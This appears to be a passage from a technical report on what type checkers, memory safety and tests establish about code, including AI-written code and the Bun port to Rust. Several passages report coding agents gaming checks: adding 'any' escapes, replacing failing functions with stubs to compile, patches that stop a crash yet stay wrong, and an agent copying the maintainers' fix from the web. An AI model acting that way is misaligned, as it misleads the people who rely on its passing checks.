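Programmers can bypass the TypeScript checker in several other ways. A type assertion, `value as number[]`, makes the checker treat `value` as an array of numbers without confirming that it is one. A non-null assertion, `value!`, makes the checker assume that `value` is neither `null` nor `undefined`. The comment `@ts-expect-error` suppresses errors on the next line.

Some of TypeScript's unsoundness needs no escape at all:

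```ts
const nums: number[] = [1, 2];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = nums;
mixed.push("three");
```

Both names refer to the same list, so `nums` now contains a string. The language's designers accepted gaps like this one because a type checker without them would reject a lot of ordinary JavaScript. Users may agree. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites a study by Hoeflich and colleagues in which developers sometimes preferred unsound type declarations.

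Suppressing a type error can be the honest choice when fixing it would change what the code does. *AgenticTyper* (2026) has AI agents add types to old JavaScript projects without changing their behaviour. After each edit, a tool compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent to any difference. If the agent cannot fix a type error without changing behaviour, it suppresses the error with `@ts-expect-error`, and if the cause is a real bug, it marks the place for a person to review. The project can then pass the type checker with known bugs in it, so a reviewer has to read the suppressions as well as the type checker's result.

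### How often coding agents use the escapes

The most direct measurement comes from Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026), in *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*. They studied pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from a public dataset that they accessed in October 2025. They used pattern matching and then a pair of GPT-4o agents to select the TypeScript requests that involved types, which left 545 from five coding agents and 269 from people.

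The agents added `any` nine times as often as people did, an average of 2.16 times per request against 0.24. They also used more type assertions and non-null assertions. Among the agents, GitHub Copilot removed more `any`s than it added, while Cursor added 2.46 for each one it removed.

The ninefold difference in `any` use probably exaggerates how much the habits of agents and people differ. Lee and colleagues report counts per request without adjusting for the size of the change, and larger changes give more opportunities to use every type feature. The agents used more of every advanced type feature in the study, including the safe ones, with 5.5 to 6.7 different features per request compared with 2.7 for people. The number of `any`s also varied widely between requests, so the gap between the averages was only about a third of a standard deviation.

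Lee and colleagues conclude that the agents put compiling ahead of long-term type soundness. That priority would explain the counts, but so would larger changes or different kinds of task. The study did not examine why the agents added each `any`.

They also report that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and 25.3% of people's, and suggest that type problems may be slipping through review. But projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of people's, so most of the human requests had apparently received no decision. Among requests with a decision, these figures imply that projects accepted about 52% from agents and 91% from people, which does not suggest that reviewers favour the agents.

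If an agent is rewarded for reducing the number of reported errors, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, then in TypeScript it can remove an error either by correcting the value or by changing the type to `any`. A trainer who uses type checking as a reward would have to count new escapes from the checker, such as `any`, as failures, or at least limit them.

### What type checkers catch in people's code

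In *To Type or Not to Type*, Gao, Bird and Barr (2017) asked how many real JavaScript bugs a type checker would have caught. They randomly sampled 400 bugs that had reached the shared code of public GitHub projects and that developers had later fixed. For each bug, they took the version just before the fix, added type annotations by hand around the faulty code, and ran the type checkers TypeScript 2.0 and Facebook's Flow 0.30.

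In their simplest example, a function is meant to add two numbers, but the program calls it with 3 and the string "0". JavaScript joins them into "30". After the researchers annotate both parameters as numbers, the type checkers report the string as an error.

The type annotations had to be consistent with a correct version of the program. Without this rule, a researcher could claim to detect any bug by annotating the sum of two numbers as a boolean, which the type checker would reject.

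Each checker caught 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 18.5%. The two sets largely overlapped, so together the checkers caught 63. Each checker therefore had a false acceptance rate a of about 0.85 for these bugs.

Among the bugs that neither checker caught, 78% were failures to implement the specification. The next most common kind was strings with the wrong content, such as an incorrect web address or a malformed database query. A type checker accepts an incorrect address because it is still a string.

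The 15% is low partly because these bugs had already survived whatever testing and review the projects did. The researchers also could not count the mistakes that developers catch with a type checker before sharing their code. On the other hand, they had read each fix before annotating the code, so they knew where to look. The estimate assumes that the original developers would have annotated just as thoroughly and acted on every error.

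The result also depends on how strict the checker is. TypeScript 2.0 introduced an option that treats missing values as type errors, and it caught 22 bugs that version 1.8 had missed, an increase of 58%. TypeScript has changed a lot since then, so the 15% figure describes the checkers of 2016 better than today's.

In a comparison of whole projects, Bogner and Merkel found TypeScript code to be of higher quality and easier to understand than JavaScript code, but not significantly less prone to bugs, according to *Do Developers Read Type Information?*. However, differences between the projects and the teams that wrote them could hide an effect of the size that Gao and colleagues found by testing each bug directly.

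### Forcing a model to write well-typed code

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures in TypeScript written by six open models, and syntax errors caused the other 6%. They built a system that blocks type errors as the model writes.

Each time a language model proposes a token of code, the system checks whether the code so far, including that token, can be completed into a well-typed program. If it can't, the system sets the token's probability to zero and samples another. An ordinary type checker can't make this check because it works only on complete programs.

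In one example, CodeLlama, one of the six models, has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs a string. Closing the bracket would be a type error. The system searches for operations that turn a number into a string, finds `.toString()`, and so allows the model to continue with it. CodeLlama then completed the program correctly.

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set of short exercises. When the models wrote solutions from a description, compilation errors fell by about 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% on average in relative terms, so a model that had solved 50% of the problems would now solve 51.75%.

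The system covers only part of TypeScript. To estimate the effect of full coverage, the researchers kept every program that already compiled and regenerated only the others under the constraint. Any gain must therefore come from regenerated programs, which makes it possible to work out from the published figures how many of them passed. The table covers HumanEval, where each model wrote 636 programs:

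| Model | Failed to compile, before → after | Passed the tests, before → after | Newly compiling programs | Additional passes | Compiled but failed the tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 → 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% | 59 | 7 | 400 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 → 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% | 58 | 15 | 332 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 → 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% | 15 | 14 | 114 |

When Qwen2.5, the strongest of the three models, produced a program with type errors, the logic was usually right, so almost every program whose types the constraint corrected also passed the tests. But Qwen2.5 made few type errors, so the constraint could add few passing programs. Gemma 2 2B made many, but most of its corrected programs were still wrong for other reasons.

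The constraint leaves the model to choose the correct value, as one of the case studies shows. DeepSeek Coder wrote a loop to find the largest divisor of a number but returned nothing if the loop ended without finding one. The system forced it to add another statement, and the model wrote `return 1`, which was correct, though `return 0` would also have passed the type checker.

The gain was larger in a repair task, where a model must fix a program that does not compile, given the compiler's message. Passes rose by 37% on average, again in relative terms. Every program in this task starts with a compilation error, so the constraint can help in more cases. The weaker models also raised the average considerably. On HumanEval, Gemma 2 2B went from 11.6% to 20.9%, and Qwen2.5 from 65.4% to 71.2%.

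The constraint also makes the type checker less useful for judging the finished code. Among the Gemma 2 2B programs that failed their tests, the share that passed type checking rose from about 77% without the constraint to about 90% with it, because many programs that used to fail type checking now passed it and were still wrong.

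## What does memory safety guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Type soundness theorems assume that a value stays the same until the program changes it. C and C++ do not guarantee this, because a faulty write to one variable can overwrite another. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use at that moment. An access is spatially safe if it stays inside the object it is meant for, such as an array, and temporally safe if that object still exists.

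This C fragment breaks both rules. Suppose `xs` is an array of four integers:

```c
int copy[3];
for (int i = 0; i <= 3; i++)
    copy[i] = xs[i];

int *ys = malloc(3 * sizeof(int));
free(ys);
int first = ys[0];
```

C numbers array elements from 0, so `copy` has elements 0, 1 and 2. The loop should stop at 2 but continues to 3. Its last pass overwrites whatever follows the array in memory, which is a spatial error called a buffer overrun.

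The last line is a use-after-free, a temporal error. `ys` still contains the old address after the call to `free`, but another part of the program may be using that memory, perhaps to store a password. Both errors are undefined behaviour, and attackers use errors like them to read secrets or take control of a program.

### How Rust excludes these errors

Rust prevents overruns mainly by checking each array index when the program runs. If the index is out of range, the program panics, meaning that it stops what it is doing with an error message. For temporal errors, Rust relies on rules that the compiler enforces before the program runs:

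- Every value has one owner, such as a variable. When the owner goes out of scope, the program frees the value.
- Assigning a list to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves ownership. The compiler rejects any later use of the old name.
- Code can borrow a value through a reference without owning it. A value can have many read-only references at once, or one that permits changes, but not both. No reference may outlive the value.

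The borrowing rule excludes some use-after-free errors in which nobody wrote `free`:

```rust
let mut xs = vec![3, 1, 2];
let first = &xs[0];
xs.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

If the list has outgrown its block of memory, `push` moves it to a larger block and frees the old one. `first` would then refer to freed memory. The compiler rejects the program because `push` changes `xs` while `first` still borrows from it. Like the type checkers, Rust's compiler rejects some safe programs. It would reject a version of this one that reserved room for four numbers in advance, although nothing would move in that case.

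*RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) gave a machine-checked proof of the guarantee for λRust, a small formal language that has Rust's ownership and borrowing but omits some features, such as traits. Rust's standard library contains code that the typing rules cannot check, so the proof had to cover more than those rules. The researchers therefore defined what it means for code to behave safely at a given type. They proved that all code the type checker accepts meets this definition, and worked out what the author of an unchecked library must prove to show that the library meets it too.

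If every library passes, a program that combines them with checked code has no undefined behaviour. This rules out data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. The researchers completed the proofs for several standard libraries and, while doing so, found an error in `Mutex`, Rust's lock for shared data.

### What "unsafe" changes

The compiler cannot check some necessary operations, such as following a raw pointer or calling a function written in C. Rust allows them only inside a block marked `unsafe`. The usual rules for references still apply there, but the code's author must show that the extra operations are valid.

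Rust programmers call a library sound if no safe code that calls it can cause undefined behaviour. A program that uses an unsound library can read freed memory even if the program's author never wrote `unsafe`. Counting `unsafe` blocks gives a reviewer a starting point, but a fault in one block can affect code anywhere in the program.

### What safe Rust still permits

Even with no faulty `unsafe` code anywhere, many kinds of mistake remain:

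- Wrong results. A Rust version of `sort_c` drops repeated numbers without breaking any rule of ownership.
- Panics. An index out of range or a division by zero stops the work in progress, which in a server can mean an outage.
- Deadlocks. Two threads can each wait forever for a lock that the other holds.
- Memory leaks. Two values that keep each other alive through reference counts are never freed, and the standard library has a safe function, `mem::forget`, that skips a value's clean-up.
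- Security flaws in the logic. A program can skip a password check or paste a user's text into a database query.

Rust also defines the result of some operations that C leaves undefined. By default, integer overflow panics in a debug build and wraps around in a release build. A release build of `can_add_one` in Rust would therefore give the right answer for the largest integer, whereas a C compiler may remove the check.

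### Sanitizers check only the runs they see

AddressSanitizer gives running C and C++ programs some of this protection. The compiler adds a check before memory accesses, and the tool surrounds each object with forbidden zones and delays the reuse of freed memory. It would stop the fragment above at the fourth write to `copy` or, if the loop were corrected, at the read of `ys[0]`.

The tool can report an error only if it occurs during a run. If the loop copied as many numbers as the user supplied, tests with three or fewer numbers would not reveal the error. The tool also misses an access that jumps over a forbidden zone into another live object.

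Miri does a similar job for Rust by interpreting the program and looking for undefined behaviour. According to its documentation, Miri cannot establish soundness. An error it finds proves the code unsound, but a clean run covers only one way of using the code, in one execution. The compiler's rules, by contrast, cover every execution of the safe code.

### Patches that stop the crash

Benchmarks for security patches often test a patch on a single proof of concept, an input known to trigger the bug, and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes on it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much this check misses.

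The three researchers, from Northwestern University, collected 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. They gave an AI agent each faulty project with a description of the bug. They then rebuilt the patched project, ran the proof of concept ten times, and ran the tests that existed before the fix. Finally, they added the tests that the project's maintainers had written for their own fix. The table gives the percentage of the 112 patches that passed each check:

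| Model | Crash stopped | Earlier tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

For Opus 4.7, the newest of the three, these figures mean that 101 patches stopped the crash, but 33 of those failed the maintainers' tests. Judged by the maintainers' tests, 44 patches were wrong, and the crash check accepted 33 of them, a false acceptance rate of 75%.

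A bug in PHP's `range()` function shows how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. The function builds a list of values between two endpoints. To check whether both endpoints were strings, it did arithmetic on the internal codes for their types, which gave the wrong answer for some pairs of different types. On `range(9.9, [])`, it treated a non-string as a string and crashed.

The maintainers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types. Le and colleagues compare this with a defensive patch that leaves the faulty decision in place. That patch raises an error just before the crash if either endpoint is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's earlier tests. But PHP should accept `range(9.9, '0')`, converting the string to a number, and the defensive patch rejects that call. Only the maintainers' new test, which checks the exact list this call returns, distinguishes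 the two patches.

The maintainers' tests can also reject good patches. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that such tests encode details like the preferred way to fix the bug, which a valid patch might not follow. Some of the 33 patches may therefore be correct. Le and colleagues ran each configuration once and chose projects with good tests, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other bugs.

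Other studies found a gap of similar size. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that when people examined patches by hand, 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from another baseline agent had passed every automatic check but were wrong. The rates for the more accurate of the competition's own systems were 16% to 21%.

Newer models rarely fail the crash check. In *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities with one crashing input each. On the paper's new set of 213 tasks, the three best agents stopped the crash more than 97% of the time, but solved only 56.8% to 59.2% of the tasks when the benchmark also checked security and behaviour.

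Extra information can also raise the crash score much more than it improves the patches. When Le and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.0 the proof of concept for the Go bugs as readable source code, the share of crashes stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. The share of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

The harness can inflate or deflate the results. In one case study, an agent with web search fetched the maintainers' fix and followed it. In another, an agent fixed the bug correctly and improved a test, but the maintainers' test file conflicted with its edit, so the harness recorded a failure. The study's standard harness disables the web tools and restores the test files before adding the new tests.

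### Translating C into safe Rust

Translating a C program into safe Rust would remove whole classes of memory error, but the translation could change what the program does. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this task with 100 C projects averaging 958 lines. People wrote a safe Rust interface for each project and adapted its C tests. A translation succeeded if it followed the interface, compiled and passed all the tests.

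The models had one attempt, followed by up to three rounds of repair. In one version of the experiment they saw only compiler errors during repair, and in the other they also saw failing tests. Each cell gives the percentage of projects that compiled, then the percentage that passed the tests:

| Model | First attempt | Repair with compiler errors | Repair with failing tests too |
|---|---|---|---|
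| OpenAI o1 | 32 / 15 | 69 / 28 | 54 / 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 / 13 | 54 / 23 | 49 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 7 | 52 / 18 | 42 / 22 |

Compiler feedback more than doubled the number of o1's projects that compiled, to 69, but 41 of these still failed their tests. Test feedback raised the number that passed but lowered the number that compiled. Khatry and colleagues attribute the drop to bolder changes that introduced new type and borrowing errors.

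The compiler caught many ownership mistakes. Borrowing errors appeared in 42 of o1's first attempts and in 9 projects after repair. Unfinished functions were harder to eliminate. They affected 46 of Claude 3.7's projects after repair, often because a model had reached its output limit.

Almost no translations used `unsafe`, which the prompts had forbidden. Without such a rule, the share of translations that compile is much weaker evidence of memory safety. Older translation tools such as c2rust keep much of C's pointer handling and put it in `unsafe` blocks, so their output can compile as Rust and still contain the original memory errors.

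The pass rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are far stronger. Even for those older models, the rates don't strictly measure correctness, because the prompts included the tests, and the original C tests ran only 67% of the code on average in the 25 projects where the researchers measured coverage.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A much larger translation followed in May 2026. Jarred Sumner had written Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, mostly in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. He has an interest in the result because Anthropic, which develops Claude, owns Bun and employs him.

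Before the rewrite, the Bun team ran its test suite with AddressSanitizer on every change and fed Bun random inputs around the clock, but users still encountered use-after-free crashes and leaks. According to Bun's plan for the rewrite, quoted in *TWiR quote of the week*, 75 past bugs would not have compiled in a language with Rust's ownership rules and automatic clean-up. The team expected other kinds of bugs, such as races with the garbage collector, to survive in any language.

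Sumner relied on the compiler, the existing test suite, and reviews by separate instances of Claude, which he told to look for faults. Each check missed things that another caught.

The compiler reported about 16,000 errors once all the code was in place. When told to make everything compile, Claude began replacing faulty functions with stubs. Sumner then instructed the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long comment to justify them.

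The reviewers also found a memory error in Rust code that compiled. The code passed a block of memory to libuv, a C library, and called a libuv function to close a connection. libuv closes the connection later and keeps a pointer to the block until then. The compiler could not track that pointer, so the program followed Rust's ownership rules and freed the block as soon as its owner went out of scope. libuv would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time.

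The tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions of Bun. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 assertions. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted. This was strong evidence that the port behaved like the original in the cases the tests covered.

It did not cover everything. By July the team knew of 19 regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In Zig, for example, Bun's `assert` evaluated its argument in every build. Claude translated one call into Rust's `debug_assert!`, which release builds remove along with its argument. The argument in that call updated a list of files, so automatic reloading of web pages worked in debug builds but broke for some users of release builds.

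Another regression shows what spatial safety adds. The Zig code had an off-by-one error in a list of filenames, and the port copied it. The port also contained a wrong placeholder for a block size, which made the error reachable in real projects. The Zig build for macOS and Linux omitted bounds checks and would have written past the end of the list. Rust's bounds check caused a panic instead, so users still had a crash but not corrupted memory.

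Sumner says about 4% of the Rust code is inside `unsafe` blocks, most of them a single line that handles a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. A bug report from May shows how one such block can undermine safe code. Random Chaos' *Bun Rust rewrite* describes a type called `PathString` that kept a pointer to some text without recording how long the text would exist. Safe code could free the text and then read it through the `PathString`, an error that Miri detected. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) records a proposed fix that would mark the function as `unsafe`, making callers responsible for keeping the text in memory.

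The new version seems more stable. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. In one test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Rust does not guarantee the absence of leaks, and the team had also improved its leak detection, so the improvement is not all due to the language. Prisma, which makes database software, tested the Rust version against a memory leak and a connection failure it had encountered in the old one, and one of its engineers told Sumner that the new version handled both.

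## What does passing a given set of tests establish?

The Rust port of Bun passed all 60,624 tests on Linux before Sumner merged it, and the team later learned of 19 regressions. These don't contradict the test result, because a pass means only that the harness reported that the suite's assertions held for the inputs and environment tested. The environment matters because the same source can behave differently elsewhere, as Bun's automatic reloading did in some release builds.

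Most people who run tests want a wider conclusion, such as that the program will work for its users. For that they need inputs that represent real use, an oracle that gives the right answers, and a harness that reports the results accurately.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed around 1970 that testing can reveal errors but cannot show their absence. This does not hold when a tester can try every permitted input. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, which a computer can often test in minutes. A function that takes a list of any length has infinitely many, so a tester cannot try them all.

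### Where the expected answers come from

Someone has to supply a test's expected output, and testers call the difficulty of doing so the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a means of checking whether its output is correct) or if working out the right output is too hard in practice. Many scientific programs are non-testable in this sense because they calculate results that nobody knows beforehand, such as how much a new bridge will bend in a storm.

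*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys ways around this. A tester can take the expected result from a written specification, or derive it from documentation, an older version or another program. Other oracles are implicit, such as the rule that a program shouldn't crash, which applies to almost any program. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the output. Implicit oracles are easy to use because they need no knowledge of the task, but they accept patches like the defensive one for PHP's `range()`.

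*LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that, even for sorting, an oracle can accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. Suppose a function must return a sorted list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list accepts a function that also scrambles the original. Now suppose the function sorts people by age, two of them are 30, and the requirement doesn't say who comes first. A test that expects one particular order rejects correct programs that return the other.

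The oracle is weakest when it comes from the code under test. A tool can run a program, record its output and assert that future versions match it. Such a test detects later changes, but it also records any existing bug as the expected behaviour. Liang and colleagues point out that a description written from buggy code has the same weakness, even if the test writer sees only the description.

A model that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in both. If it takes "sort" to mean "sort and remove duplicates", it will write `sort_c` and a test that checks that [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 2]. `sort_c` will pass that test and `sort_d` will fail it.

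### When the harness misreports

Wu and colleagues describe an audit of early program repair research in which Qi and colleagues re-ran archived patches and found that some test harnesses checked only a weak stand-in for the program's output. In the PHP experiments, the patched interpreter was used to help decide whether its own tests passed, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also affect the verdict.

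The problem persists in newer benchmarks. SWE-bench gives a model an open-source project's code and a real bug report from that project, then uses tests to judge the model's patch. According to Wu and colleagues, an audit called UTBoost added new tests and repaired the software that reads the test logs. The repair alone changed the recorded outcomes of 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite and 79 on SWE-bench Verified, two overlapping subsets of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues recommend that a test harness keep the name and outcome of every test it collected, so that nobody mistakes a skipped test for one that passed.

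### Lines reached and results checked

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. Statement coverage is the share of statements that run, and decision coverage is the share of possible branches that the program takes.

The two tests from the opening example, on [3, 1, 2] and [], execute every line of `sort_c`, so statement coverage is 100% even though the function still has the bug. Deleting both assertions would not lower the coverage, but the tests would then fail only if the program crashed.

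Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how well a test suite's coverage predicts its ability to find faults. They made 31,000 smaller suites by randomly selecting tests from the existing suites of five large Java programs. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of each size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on). They then used a tool to generate thousands of mutants of each program and counted how many each suite detected.

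The study used a rank correlation, which is 1 if suites with more coverage always detect more mutants and 0 if there is no relation. When suite size was ignored, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites cover more code and detect more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell to almost zero. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and the type of coverage.

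Inozemtseva and Holmes found that stricter kinds of coverage predicted how effective a test suite is little better than statement coverage did. They concluded that coverage helps developers find under-tested code but is a poor target for test quality.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that developers do not aim for a fixed number of tests, and that randomly selected suites do not resemble the ones developers write. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding size constant necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection. The paper contrasts the result with another 2014 study, by Gopinath and colleagues, which compared the existing test suites of 250 Java projects. That study found a strong correlation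 between coverage and mutant detection, and adding suite size did not improve its statistical model.

The critique is persuasive, and the low correlations do not show that raising coverage is useless. But both sides discuss averages over many suites. For any one suite, low coverage proves that some code went unchecked, but tests can reach high coverage without checking the results. Mutation score, the share of mutants that a suite detects, measures the checking more directly.

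### Judging a patch to an existing project

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench usually require a patch to pass every test in two groups, which they identify by running the project's tests before and after the developers' own fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, so they check whether the patch solves the reported problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions and check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

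Suppose a project contains `sort_a`, which returns its input unchanged, and a user reports that it doesn't sort. The developers replace it with `sort_d`, and a model proposes `sort_c`:

| Test | Old code (A) | Developers' fix (D) | Group | Model's patch (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] | fails | passes | fail-to-pass | passes |
| [] gives [] | passes | passes | pass-to-pass | passes |
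| [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 2, 2] | fails | passes | fail-to-pass | fails |
| [1, 1, 2] gives [1, 1, 2] | passes | passes | pass-to-pass | fails |

If the project has only the tests in the top two rows, the benchmark records the problem as solved. The [2, 2, 1] test would show that the patch is incomplete. The [1, 1, 2] test would show that the patch broke something, because the old code handled lists already in order.

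A fail-to-pass test may check only one example of the required behaviour. Like the maintainers' tests for security patches, it may also depend on details of the developers' fix, such as the name of a new function or the wording of an error message. If the bug report omits these details, the model cannot know them. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, which found that 10% of the descriptions lacked necessary information, in some cases an exact name or piece of text.

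Pass-to-pass tests cover only behaviour that somebody already thought to test, and they can preserve a bug. In a repair experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, adding generated tests reduced new breakages in 16 of 19 relevant cases. It made incomplete fixes better in two cases and worse in two. When a generated test takes its expected value from the faulty program, it may pass only if the program keeps the behaviour that the patch should change.

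A test can satisfy the fail-to-pass condition and still separate good patches from bad ones poorly. SWEPatchTest, another benchmark in the review by Wu and colleagues, runs generated test suites on many patches for each task. The best method's suites failed on the old code and passed on the fix for 59% of the 619 tasks, but they also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9%. This standard is strict because one misclassified patch fails the whole task. The "correct" classifications come from the original benchmarks' own tests.

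### What 300 passing tests can show

Under strict conditions, passing tests support a numerical claim. Suppose a program fails on a fraction q of the inputs that it meets in real use. A tester draws n inputs independently from that use and knows the right output for each. The chance that the program passes every test is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

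The 3 in the bound 3/n, where n is the number of tests passed, appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. A program that failed on 1% or more of real inputs would pass all 300 tests less than 5% of the time, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

A program that fails on 0.5% of its inputs satisfies a 1% bound on the failure rate but is still incorrect, so 95% confidence in that bound doesn't mean the program is 95% likely to be correct. A 1% failure rate is also high for heavily used software, since a service with a million requests a day could fail on 10,000 of them. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests, all of which must pass.

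Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If the compiler removes the check in the C function `can_add_one`, the function gives the wrong answer for one integer in 4.3 billion. A tester who drew integers at random would need about 12.9 billion draws for a 95% chance of finding that integer, about three times as many tests as trying every integer once.

Few test suites are random samples of real use, because developers write tests for the cases they think of. If nobody thinks of repeated numbers, `sort_c` will pass 300 tests as easily as two, even if half of all real lists contain repeats. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, so the failure rate for ordinary users is a poor measure of security.

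Hand-picked tests can still be far better at finding faults. Suppose 2% of real lists contain a repeated number. Two random tests would miss the bug in `sort_c` 96% of the time, while a tester who suspected duplicates would find it with one test. A suite of hand-picked tests may be excellent evidence, but we cannot use the 3/n formula to derive a failure rate from it.

The bound also fails if someone keeps changing the program until it passes, even when the tests are a random sample. Suppose every program a model writes fails on 2% of real inputs, a different 2% each time. Any one program has about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300 tests. If the model writes 1,000 programs, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The tester would then report a failure rate below 1% for a program whose true rate is 2%. The calculation is valid only if the program is fixed before the tester draws the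 inputs, so testing the chosen program on a fresh random sample would make it valid again.

Models also revise their code in response to particular failures. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which two models revised their patches against generated tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, while the number that passed them but failed the benchmark's withheld tests rose from 50 to 64. These are net increases of 22 and 14, and GPT-4o's were 22 and 13. For both models, the patches gained through revision were much more likely to fail the withheld tests than the ones that had passed at the start.

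### How likely is a passing program to be correct?

The 3/n bound applies to the failure rate of one fixed program, but someone choosing among generated programs usually wants to know how likely a program that passed is to be functionally correct. That probability depends on the false acceptance rate a, the false rejection rate r and the share p of correct programs among all those tested.

Of all the programs, a share (1 − r)p are correct and pass, and a share a(1 − p) are incorrect and pass. The probability is the correct part of the total:

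P(correct given pass) = (1 − r)p / [(1 − r)p + a(1 − p)]

This equals one minus the share of accepted programs that are wrong, from the start of the report. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are correct, so p = 0.1. Suppose also that the tests never reject a correct program, so r = 0:

| False acceptance rate a | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | P(correct given pass) |
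|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9 | 92% |

Almost half the programs that pass the tests here are wrong, even though the tests catch nine wrong programs in ten. As with the sorting candidates, a program that passed the same tests would be more likely to be correct if more of the programs had been correct to begin with.

The share of wrong programs that a given set of tests accepts depends on the model that wrote them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, using a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes, which a few simple tests are less likely to reveal.

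A pass can still be more trustworthy when it comes from the stronger model, because p, the share of its programs that are right, is higher. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of its programs right and the strong one 85%. With Iyengar's values of a, the formula gives about an 88% chance that a passing program from the weak model is right, and about 95% for the strong model. "False positive rate" can mean either the share of wrong programs that pass or the share of passing programs that are wrong. In this example, the strong model has a higher rate in the first sense and a lower rate in the second.

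### Trying again until a program passes

A user can run a cheap, weak model many times and keep the first program that passes the tests, hoping to match a stronger model that costs more. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that imperfect tests limit how well this method can work, however many attempts the model makes.

The ceiling follows from the formula. Each attempt passes with probability s = (1 − r)p + a(1 − p). If it fails, the user discards it and starts again, with the same chances as before. Whichever attempt passes first, it is correct with probability P(correct given pass). More attempts make it more likely that something passes but don't make the passing program more likely to be correct. For up to N attempts, Iyengar's formula is

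P(user ends with a correct program) = P(correct given pass) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ]

With p = 0.1, a = 0.1 and r = 0, it gives:

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | The user ends with a correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 46% |
| 50 | 99% | 53% |

After 50 attempts the model has almost certainly written a correct program, but nearly half the time the user has already accepted a wrong one. However many attempts the model makes, the user ends up with a correct program at most 53% of the time, so it can't match a model that gets 60% of its programs right at the first attempt.

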